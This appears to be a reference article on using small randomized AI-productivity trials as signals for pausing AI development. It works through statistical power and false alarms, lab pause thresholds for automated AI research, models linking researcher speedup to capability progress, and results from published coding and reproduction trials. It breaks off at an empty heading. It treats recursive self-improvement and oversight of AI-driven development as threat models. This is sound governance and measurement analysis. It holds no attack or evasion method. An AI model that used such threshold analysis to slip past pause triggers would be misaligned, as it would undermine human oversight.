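# Statistical power and false alarms in small AI productivity trials used as pause signals

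## What a speedup trial measures and how it could trigger a pause

A speedup trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much faster people finish their work when they are allowed to use AI. Some AI companies and researchers have tied extra safeguards, or a pause in development, to the point when AI has sped up AI research by a set factor, often two. A trial in which AI researchers work with and without AI seems like the natural way to tell when AI has reached that point. Whether a trial of a few dozen people could do this reliably is largely a statistical question.

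### The feedback loop and the pause signal

AI companies employ people who write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models. If a model makes those people faster, the next model arrives sooner and is better at the same work, which makes them faster again. The outcome that worries people most is "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without humans driving each step. Fortune (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, see their own company heading that way, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase and engineers shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, though, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly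 an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A trial that times people at their work avoids that particular problem.

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) considers a lab that halves the computing power it needs to train a given model every year. If AI tripled that pace, the requirement would fall eightfold in a year, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no extra training compute. He worries that dangerous abilities would then arrive just when a lab most needs to be careful, and that rivals could no longer judge one another's progress by counting chips. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) add that governments and safety teams could fall behind, and that a stolen model might keep improving after the theft. They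 also acknowledge that a rapid feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, may never happen. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues found a similar split among observers, some of whom regard AI in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

A pause signal is an observation that, by prior agreement, obliges a developer or a government to slow down or stop. The stop can be short. Davidson wants a lab that sees unusually fast progress to halt at least temporarily while it works out whether AI is the cause. A stop can also last until safeguards are ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The most drastic response is an industry-wide halt. Anthropic called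 for one in June 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company would slow or stop only if rival labs verifiably did the same. Larger responses require better measurements, because a mistaken two-week hold is a nuisance, while a mistaken worldwide halt would be very expensive and would probably discredit the next alarm.

### A trial with eight tasks

Suppose a programmer has eight tasks to do. Before each one she flips a coin, and she may use AI only if it lands heads. If she chose for herself, she would use AI on the tasks it handles well, and the comparison would mix the effect of AI with differences in task difficulty. In this invented example, the coin lands heads four times. The four tasks without AI take her 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and the four with AI take 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 hours.

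The speedup factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Her average is 3.75 hours without AI and 1.875 with it, so the factor is 2x. A tool that slows people down has a factor below 1. If work takes 19% longer with the tool, the factor is 1/1.19, or 0.84x.

Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of that factor, the log speedup. It is 0 for no effect, 0.405 for a 1.5x speedup, 0.693 for a 2x speedup, and −0.693 for a tool that doubles the time a task takes. Gains and losses of the same proportion are then equally far from zero, and a single very long task affects the result less. In the example, the mean log time is 1.242 without AI and 0.549 with it, a difference of 0.693.

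If she repeated the trial with eight new tasks of the same kind, she would almost certainly get a different answer, because some tasks turn out harder than they look. The standard error is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true value due to chance alone. Within each group of four, the logarithms of her times have a variance of 0.215. Dividing that by four for each group, adding the two results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.33.

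The 95% interval is calculated from the standard error so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. In a large trial, it extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Eight tasks give only a rough idea of the spread, so the multiplier here is 2.45 and the interval runs from −0.11 to 1.50 on the log scale, which converts to a speedup of 0.90x to 4.5x. Although every time in her list with AI is exactly half of one in the list without, the data are compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a speedup of more than four times.

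Suppose a lab sets a trigger by agreeing beforehand to pause if the estimate is above 2x. Chance can cause a miss, where the true speedup is at least 2x but the trigger does not fire, or a false alarm, where the trigger fires although the true speedup is below 2x. If AI makes this programmer 1.5 times as fast, the true log speedup is 0.405. An error of 0.288, less than one standard error, is enough to push the estimate past 0.693, the log of 2. If chance errors follow a bell curve, about one such trial in five would give a false alarm.

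Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given true size. By convention, a trial detects a speedup when its whole 95% interval lies above 1x, and researchers commonly plan for 80% power. With a standard error of 0.33, the eight-task interval lies above 1x only if the estimated log speedup exceeds 0.80, which is a speedup of about 2.2x. A true 2x speedup has a log of 0.693, so a trial this small would detect it only about 40% of the time.

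### Triggers that companies have adopted

In their written policies, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses the result of a randomized trial as the test for its threshold on AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is the most detailed company text. Under the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". To meet the second condition, the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the "fastest rate of extended progress" (over at least three model generations) it saw before AI contributed much to the research.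 It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from AI taking over research or engineering work, rather than from more staff or computing power, so that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

Doubling here means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined gain of 9x. A year at double that rate would bring 81x. This is a progress speedup, which measures how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI helped. A trial measures researcher speedup, or how much faster people do their research work with AI. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' speed need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified which speedup it meant in an April update, after readers of an earlier version had been unsure.

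The July revision made a trial even less able to show that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic decided not to count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. A trial compares work with and without AI at the same moment. It could show researchers working five times as fast with AI while the company's models improved at their old pace because something else had become scarcer. On Anthropic's reading, the threshold would not have been crossed in that case.

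Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to respond with safeguards that include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work and systematic checks on Claude's behavior. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor is about to build a comparable model. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, all competitors with comparable models can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it can too. Elsewhere it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

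Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide the matter. It publishes its judgment every three to six months in a risk report, which its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve. The February 2026 report relied in part on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, replied that the survey results "provide little evidence about the level of overall risk", partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and in a small sample a single response can have a large effect on the result.

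METR staff then spent 11 weeks investigating for themselves. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they examined performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a fuller list from METR that includes "AI speedup analyses" but no randomized trial. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning. This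 is an argument for trials, because a lab could publish a speedup estimate and its interval without revealing how it trains its models.

OpenAI sets a higher bar in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches a "High" capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Either of two indicators marks the Critical level for AI self-improvement: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a "generational model improvement" at roughly five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months. Neither indicator is a trial result. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" means. It proposes instead a halt when METR's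 "time horizon", the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, passes two months.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's 2026 announcement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments, is an example of how it handles doubt in another field. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Clymer and colleagues, describes the danger as misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". That description does not include a speedup factor.

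### Proposals from researchers

Davidson, who calls his paper a rough research note, comes closest to an actual pause rule. His danger threshold is AI that could "accelerate the lab's pace of software progress by 3X" compared with 2020–23. Software progress means improvement from better algorithms, data and tools, with computing power held fixed. Because the pace might rise quickly once it reached 3x, he would act at 2x. The warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, plausibly due to AI. He chose the long window so that a short run of luck wouldn't trigger the warning, but if AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough. He says the lab should then pause unless it already has strong protections, including security that can withstand a hostile state, safeguards against AI systems that corrupt the development process, and an outside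 body that signs off on major decisions.

The main evidence here is the lab's own record of software progress, which Davidson wants the lab to update every two months. He expects the cause of that progress to be obvious to people inside the lab, but thinks trials and staff surveys could settle remaining doubts and give outsiders "visibility into the judgment call".

In one case, he gives trials a larger role, including as a direct trigger for a pause. He says a lab should also test whether AI can carry out research tasks on its own, in case acceleration comes too suddenly to show up in the record of past progress. If a model passes that test but the lab doubts that the model would speed up research much, the lab could pause, give a few employees access, and run a trial and a survey. If it then decides to go ahead, it should design a new test or trial "that, if passed, would cause them to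 pause". The note's main text does not specify what speedup to look for or how many people to include in the trial.

Clymer and colleagues wrote their thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 participants and describe them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Their proposal says developers should have certain safeguards in place by the time a threshold is reached, but it doesn't require a pause. Threshold Two concerns AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and the help of only a handful of people. They list controlled trials of how much AI helps employees among the possible indicators, along with measures of algorithmic progress and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. They propose no specific metric because they think the relevant evidence is hard to specify ahead of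 time.

Threshold One is closer to what a trial measures. A lab reaches it when going without AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than "laying off half of the lab's software engineers and researchers". The paper's suggested indicators for this threshold are the amount of code that agents write, the length of the tasks they can handle and the opinions of technical staff. But the definition compares work with and without AI, so we can convert it into a speedup factor with some arithmetic that is not in the paper. Suppose a lab has N equally productive researchers, AI makes each of them s times as fast, and output depends only on total research labor. The lab has N × s units of labor with AI and N without it. If it keeps AI but lays off half the staff, it has N × s / 2. Giving up AI is the bigger loss when N is less than N × s / 2, so on these assumptions the lab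 reaches Threshold One when the researcher speedup exceeds 2x.

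## Faster researchers and faster AI progress are different quantities

"Twice as fast" can describe a task that takes half as long, a researcher who gets twice as much done in a week, or AI capabilities that improve at double their old pace. A trial measures task time, while Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress and OpenAI's concerns five times the old pace. Using a trial result to estimate the pace of progress means converting task time to researcher output, then researcher output to AI progress, and each conversion usually shrinks the speedup.

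### From a task to a researcher's output

METR (2026) illustrates the first conversion with a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The original day's work of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. If the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5x. If the engineer allocates time sensibly, the value of the work increases by a factor between those two figures.

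The larger the speedup, the more it can differ from the gain in value. If AI cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the speedup would be 1.67x on the old mix of work and 3x on the new mix, while value would rise 2.24x under METR's example formula. Part of the gap comes from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Developers in the trial that METR (2026) described in February chose their own tasks, so its result applies to the mix they submitted. People seem to notice the difference between speed and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a 3x change in speed, but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work.

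Thomas Kwa, also at METR, estimated how much research output would rise given Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. In Cobb-Douglas, the simplest economic formula for combining two inputs, output is the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its share. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5x, and some METR colleagues disagree with the modeling. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same function, a rough figure from METR's early-2025 trial, the estimate falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

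Converting a trial result into a researcher speedup is harder than Kwa's calculation, because a trial measures the time per task and not the amount of code that people choose to write. The conversion therefore depends heavily on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as experiment planning. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can easily replace another and below 1 when each is of little use without the other. Putting a trial result of 2x on coding into Kwa's formula gives a researcher speedup of 1.37x at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41x at 1 and 1.5x at 2. These are close, but a trial result of 10x gives 2.3x, 3.2x or 5.5x at the same elasticities. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) derives a related result for research in general. When tasks depend on one another, each further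 improvement in AI at the tasks it already does adds less to the pace of progress than the one before.

### Cotra's derivation

The second conversion is from researcher speed to the speed of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster researchers must be working for that to be true.

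Cotra attributes better models to two sources, more training compute and better methods. She calls better methods "compute multipliers" because a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as extra chips. Researchers improve only the methods. For AI progress to double in speed while training compute grows at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast, by her estimate roughly 2.5x to 3x.

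A short calculation, separate from hers, gives the same range. Let s be the share of ordinary progress that comes from better methods, and m the factor by which AI speeds up their improvement. Compute and methods multiply, so their growth rates add, and the progress speedup is (1 − s) + s × m. The pace of progress therefore doubles when m = 1 + 1/s, which is 3x if methods supply half of ordinary progress and 2.5x if they supply two thirds. The first case matches Anthropic's example of an 81x year, in which algorithms must supply 27x, or three ordinary years' worth, if compute still contributes 3x.

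Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so labor is only one input to better methods. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, the methods speedup is the square root of the researcher speedup when experiment compute does not change. A 2.5x or 3x methods speedup therefore requires a 6.25x or 9x researcher speedup. Cotra gives a wider range of 4x to 9x because she allows for the possibility that methods needed to speed up only 2x, given the uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

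Cotra's last step accounts for falling returns. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this and kept progress steady. A faster pace requires faster growth in labor, and since hiring has not sped up much, the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months of acceleration, the necessary researcher speedup is about 10x, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x, but the METR survey suggests that such reports could reflect speed more than value.

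Cotra's 10x means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, as if living in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for every day outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would partly repeat one another's work. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this loss with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Cotra's 10x also differs from a finding that last week's tasks would have taken ten times as long without AI, which measures the speedup on the mix of work researchers do now that they have AI.

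### Running the model backwards

A trial gives the researcher speedup, so estimating the progress speedup requires working through Cotra's steps in reverse. This reference's own calculation gives equal weight to labor and experiment compute, leaves out falling returns, and assumes for now that the trial captures a researcher's whole output. A 2x researcher speedup then gives a methods speedup of √2, or 1.41x. If methods account for half of ordinary progress, the overall progress speedup is 1 + 0.5 × 0.41, or 1.21x. If they account for two thirds, it is 1.28x.

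If the trial timed only coding, and coding is half the job, a 2x result means researchers are about 1.41x faster and AI progress is only about 1.1x faster. A lab that paused because of that result would be responding to about 10% more progress per year.

The uncertainty in a researcher speedup carries over to the methods speedup. Suppose a trial finds a researcher speedup of 4x, with a 95% interval from 2x to 8x. Taking square roots gives a methods speedup of 2x, with an interval from 1.4x to 2.8x. The narrower interval is no more informative, because taking the square root also lowers the target, from 6.25x to 2.5x. On the log scale, the estimate is about 1.3 standard errors below the target in both cases.

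The same trial implies an overall progress multiplier of 1.5x (1.2x to 1.9x) if methods supply half of ordinary progress, and 1.7x (1.3x to 2.2x) if they supply two thirds. Only the second interval includes a doubling. The trial doesn't measure which share is right, and adding participants wouldn't change that.

### How firm the premises are

Equal weights are a convenient assumption. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt instead gives labor a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and assumes that algorithms drive two thirds of progress. A 4x researcher speedup then makes progress about 1.75x as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes a researcher speedup of about 5.3x. Greenblatt also finds a labor weight of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. In the same formula, doubling the rate would then take a speedup of 3.7x or 21x. Varying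 this one unknown exponent gives a wider range than the 2x to 8x interval in the example above.

Other estimates differ partly because they are for different quantities. Kwa uses Greenblatt's weights but gets 3.5x, because that estimate is for doubling the pace of research and development and leaves out growth in training compute. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, so 5.3x is the closer match. Redwood Research says the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, implies about 8x.

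Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a far larger productivity gain. The document it published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 reported a gain of about 4x and put the requirement at roughly ten times that, or 40x. For 40x to be right, labor's weight in the formula used here would have to be only 0.25 to 0.3. Redwood Research doubted the requirement and asked Anthropic to publish the model behind the estimate or have outsiders review it.

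All these formulas assume that enough labor can always make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between staff and compute as their relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so labor could replace compute easily. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models that compute could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. Their data cannot settle which result is right, because they had 27 data points and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

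The difference could decide whether a trial-based trigger makes sense at all. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, methods could never improve more than twice as fast on a fixed supply of experiment compute. Overall progress would then speed up by at most 1.5x to 1.7x, so no trial result, however large, would indicate a doubling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots a milder bottleneck, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, where the ceiling is about 32x. In that case, the researcher speedup needed to double progress rises only from 6x–9x to 8x–12x. At the far extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on compute, so faster researchers would add nothing.

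AI researchers disagree about this too. Some of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought better labor could make much better use of a lab's compute by removing subtle bugs, stopping failed experiments early and getting more out of each run. Others expected little from it. Some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so small experiments cannot always replace large ones. Compute bottlenecks would tend not to show up in a small trial, because a few dozen people working faster do not create the queue for chips that a whole company would.

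METR's assessment is some evidence against severe bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly 2x speedup from labor alone rules out the strongest versions, though compute could still become the limit later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI speeds up progress by 1.7x, and stress that this matters much more than making employees 1.7x more productive. On Cotra's assumptions, a 1.7x speedup in progress would require speeding up researchers by about 4x to 6x, before accounting for falling returns.

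Greenblatt's April estimate of the researcher speedup at Anthropic was only about 1.55x, which his formula converts to 1.18x faster AI progress. Under the same formula, 1.7x faster progress would require a 3.7x researcher speedup. Either researchers sped up enormously in half a year, the April estimate was too low, or labor contributes more to progress than the formula assumes. A trial inside the company could help choose between these explanations because it would measure the researcher speedup, which everyone else is inferring.

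### What size of effect to look for

The table converts the thresholds described earlier into the researcher speedup a trial would have to find. Both columns are this reference's calculations, which assume that compute keeps growing at its old rate and ignore falling returns. Accounting for falling returns would raise every figure except those in the first row.

| What the trigger refers to | Equal weights | Greenblatt's weights |
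|---|---|---|
| Researcher output, 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Software progress, 2x (Davidson's warning sign) | 4x | 3.5x |
| Software progress, 3x (Davidson's danger threshold) | 9x | 7.4x |
| Overall progress, 2x (Anthropic) | 6x to 9x | 5.3x |
| Overall progress, 5x (OpenAI) | 49x to 81x | 34x |

A trial limited to coding tasks would need to show still larger effects. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, doubling researcher output requires a 4x gain on coding, and reaching Davidson's warning sign requires 16x. Anthropic's threshold requires about 40x to 80x, so a coding trial is the wrong way to test for it. Progress at that pace would almost certainly mean that AI was also helping to choose and interpret experiments, so a trial would have to include that work.

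A 2x result is still a useful reason to take early steps, such as investigating more closely or starting security work. A trial can also give some reassurance. If it covers all research work and the top of its interval is below 4x, progress is less than 1.7x as fast as before, assuming equal weights. That is below Anthropic's threshold, but it would not be with a labor weight of 0.7.

A trigger aimed at the feedback loop itself would need at least two trials. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or compute if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using gains reported by AI engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is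 rising. Over ten points, 15% compounds to about 4x and 9% to about 2.4x. A lab testing for this would therefore run one trial now and another ten points later, and check whether the speedup had grown about fourfold, whatever its starting level.

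## The trials run so far and the intervals they produced

Two published trials produced estimates just above 2x, both with 95% intervals that include 2x. Effects were far smaller in trials where experienced developers did their own work, and in one of those trials AI slowed them down. None of the trials described here timed AI researchers at a frontier lab doing their own research, which is the work a pause trigger would be about.

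### Tasks that the researchers set

The simplest way to run a speedup trial is to give everyone the same job and let a random half use AI. In this between-person design, each participant works only with AI or only without it.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind in May and June 2022 and reported it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and asked each one to write a JavaScript web server that could read a request from a piece of text and return the right reply, without handling network traffic. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150, and the clock stopped when a participant's code passed all twelve tests.

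Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Other papers have described this as a 56% speed increase, which suggests that people worked 1.56 times as fast, but the times show they worked about 2.3 times as fast. The comparison excludes the 25 people who did not finish, so the two groups of finishers may have differed despite random assignment.

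Peng and colleagues give an interval of 21% to 89% for the reduction in time, which converts to a speedup of 1.27x to 9.1x. The upper end is so high partly because of how they seem to have calculated it. Their p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if Copilot had no effect) was 0.0017, which implies a standard error of about 27.5 minutes on the 90-minute difference. Taking two standard errors either side of the difference and dividing by the control group's average of 161 minutes gives 22% to 90%, almost exactly the published interval. This method ignores the uncertainty in the 161 minutes. It also produces very large speedups near the top of the interval, because cutting 89% of the time instead of 80% raises the speedup from 5x to 9x.

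A rough recalculation on the log scale gives a more sensible interval for the speedup, from about 1.3x to 4x. It assumes the two averages were equally uncertain, which gives each a standard error of 27.5/√2, or 19.4 minutes. The standard error of the log speedup is then √((19.4/161)² + (19.4/71)²), or 0.30. All four people who took more than 300 minutes were in the group without Copilot, so that group's average was probably less certain, which would make the standard error of the log speedup somewhat smaller.

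In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a similar trial at Google with a more realistic task. They asked 96 full-time engineers to build a service that logs messages from a fictional product. The engineers started from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and had to write new code, update the tests and get everything to pass. Half of them could use three AI features in Google's code editor, which completed code as they typed, adapted pasted code to its new setting and turned written instructions into code.

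The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. A test on the logarithms of the times gave a p-value of 0.038, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The estimate that Paradis and colleagues prefer also adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI tools. It is a 21% reduction in time, or a 1.27x speedup, with an interval of 0.97x to 1.67x, so it falls just short of significance. The interval excludes a doubling of speed on this task with these tools, but it includes the possibility that the tools didn't help.

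Other experiments with Copilot have had mixed results. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a trial at ANZ Bank in which about 100 engineers completed algorithmic tasks in Python 42.3% faster with Copilot. If that means they took 42.3% less time, the speedup is 1.73x. The paper also describes a trial with 51 new Copilot users at a multinational company that found no statistically significant differences in the data their tools recorded.

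The largest experiment, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, found that people with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. It counted completed tasks and did not measure how long they took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if AI leads people to split the same work into smaller pieces.

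Borg and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers, and measured a speedup only in the non-randomized first phase. In that phase, people added a feature to a Java web application. Those who already used and liked AI assistants worked with AI, and the rest worked without it. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI, a speedup of about 1.44x, but the groups were split by preference and may have differed in skill. In the randomized second phase, new participants extended the first-phase code without using AI. The time they took did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. This is some reassurance that the time saved with AI is not later lost to extra maintenance, though the experiment covered only one small application.

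### Developers working on their own projects

METR's trials used a within-person design, which randomizes tasks instead of people. Each participant did some tasks with AI and some without, like the programmer with the coin in the eight-task example.

For the early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, AI could not change what people chose to do. The developers received $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported their own times, including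 time spent on changes after review.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could also choose not to use AI, and did so in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with usable recordings.

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is a speedup factor of 0.84x, with an interval of 0.72x to 0.98x. The raw averages differed by 34%, which overstated the slowdown because the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder by chance. The developers' forecasts, made before the tasks were randomly assigned, showed this difference, so the researchers adjusted for them.

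The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result expected cuts of 39% and 38%, or speedups of about 1.6x. Participants in the Copilot trial underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average when the measured reduction in time was 55.8%. People's impressions in both trials would have misled someone deciding whether AI had reached a threshold, but in opposite directions.

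Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from their result because these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were old and complicated. They thought AI could still substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that more reliable AI might speed up these same developers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The pay was lower, at $50 an hour. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This is a speedup of 1.22x, with an interval of 0.92x to 1.61x. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04x, with an interval of 0.92x to 1.18x.

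METR thinks these figures are unreliable estimates of the real effect, mainly because developers who did not want to work without AI declined to take part or withheld tasks. It believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

Pooling the published results for the two groups, weighted by precision, gives a speedup of 1.07x for all 57 developers, with an interval of about 0.95x to 1.20x (this reference's calculation). The blogger TFD (2026) analyzed the individual tasks in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found nearly the same speedup, 6%. In that analysis, the speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speedup of 25%, far from a doubling.

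Comparing the two METR trials gives a rough idea of how fast things changed. The estimate was 0.84x for all 16 developers in early 2025 and 1.22x for the 10 who came back, a ratio of 1.45x. If the errors in the two trials were independent, the interval around that ratio runs from about 1.05x to 2x. The comparison is not like for like, because six of the original developers were missing, the pay was a third of the earlier rate, and the developers chose different tasks.

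### A trial on research work

The trial closest to AI research appeared in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (June 2026), a paper about a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results. Five data scientists, all co-authors of the paper, tried to reproduce one specified result from each of 20 published papers by running the original code. Ten of the papers had won awards at machine learning conferences, and the other ten were in the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4, for 50 sessions in total. At least one person attempted each paper by hand and at least one with the agent. No one worked on a paper they had come across while choosing the sample.

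Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent, after adjusting for differences between papers and between people. The log speedup was 0.7485, with a standard error of 0.092. That standard error is uncertain because the trial had only five people, and the study's correction for this leaves only 3.7 degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% interval is therefore about 2.87 instead of 1.96. The resulting interval, calculated for this reference, is 0.485 to 1.012 on the log scale, or 1.62x to 2.75x.

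The true effect on these tasks may have been larger. Five of the 25 sessions by hand stopped at the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with the agent reached it. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything itself once a person had started it, so people probably had to pay attention for less time than the session lasted.

Other features of the trial could have pushed the result upward. The participants knew which condition they were in, and as co-authors they had an interest in the outcome. The selection rules favored jobs that suit an agent, with code available in Python or R and less than 45 minutes of computing time. Researchers often reproduce a paper partly to understand it, which an agent had little need to do. The only check on whether the work was correct was a comparison of the result with the published value.

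Reproducing a result is research work, but it is a small part of the job. Suppose it takes a tenth of a researcher's time. A 2.11x speedup cuts that tenth by 53%, which saves about 5% of their total time. If AI helped with nothing else, their speedup on their original mix of work would be 1.06x.

### The intervals side by side

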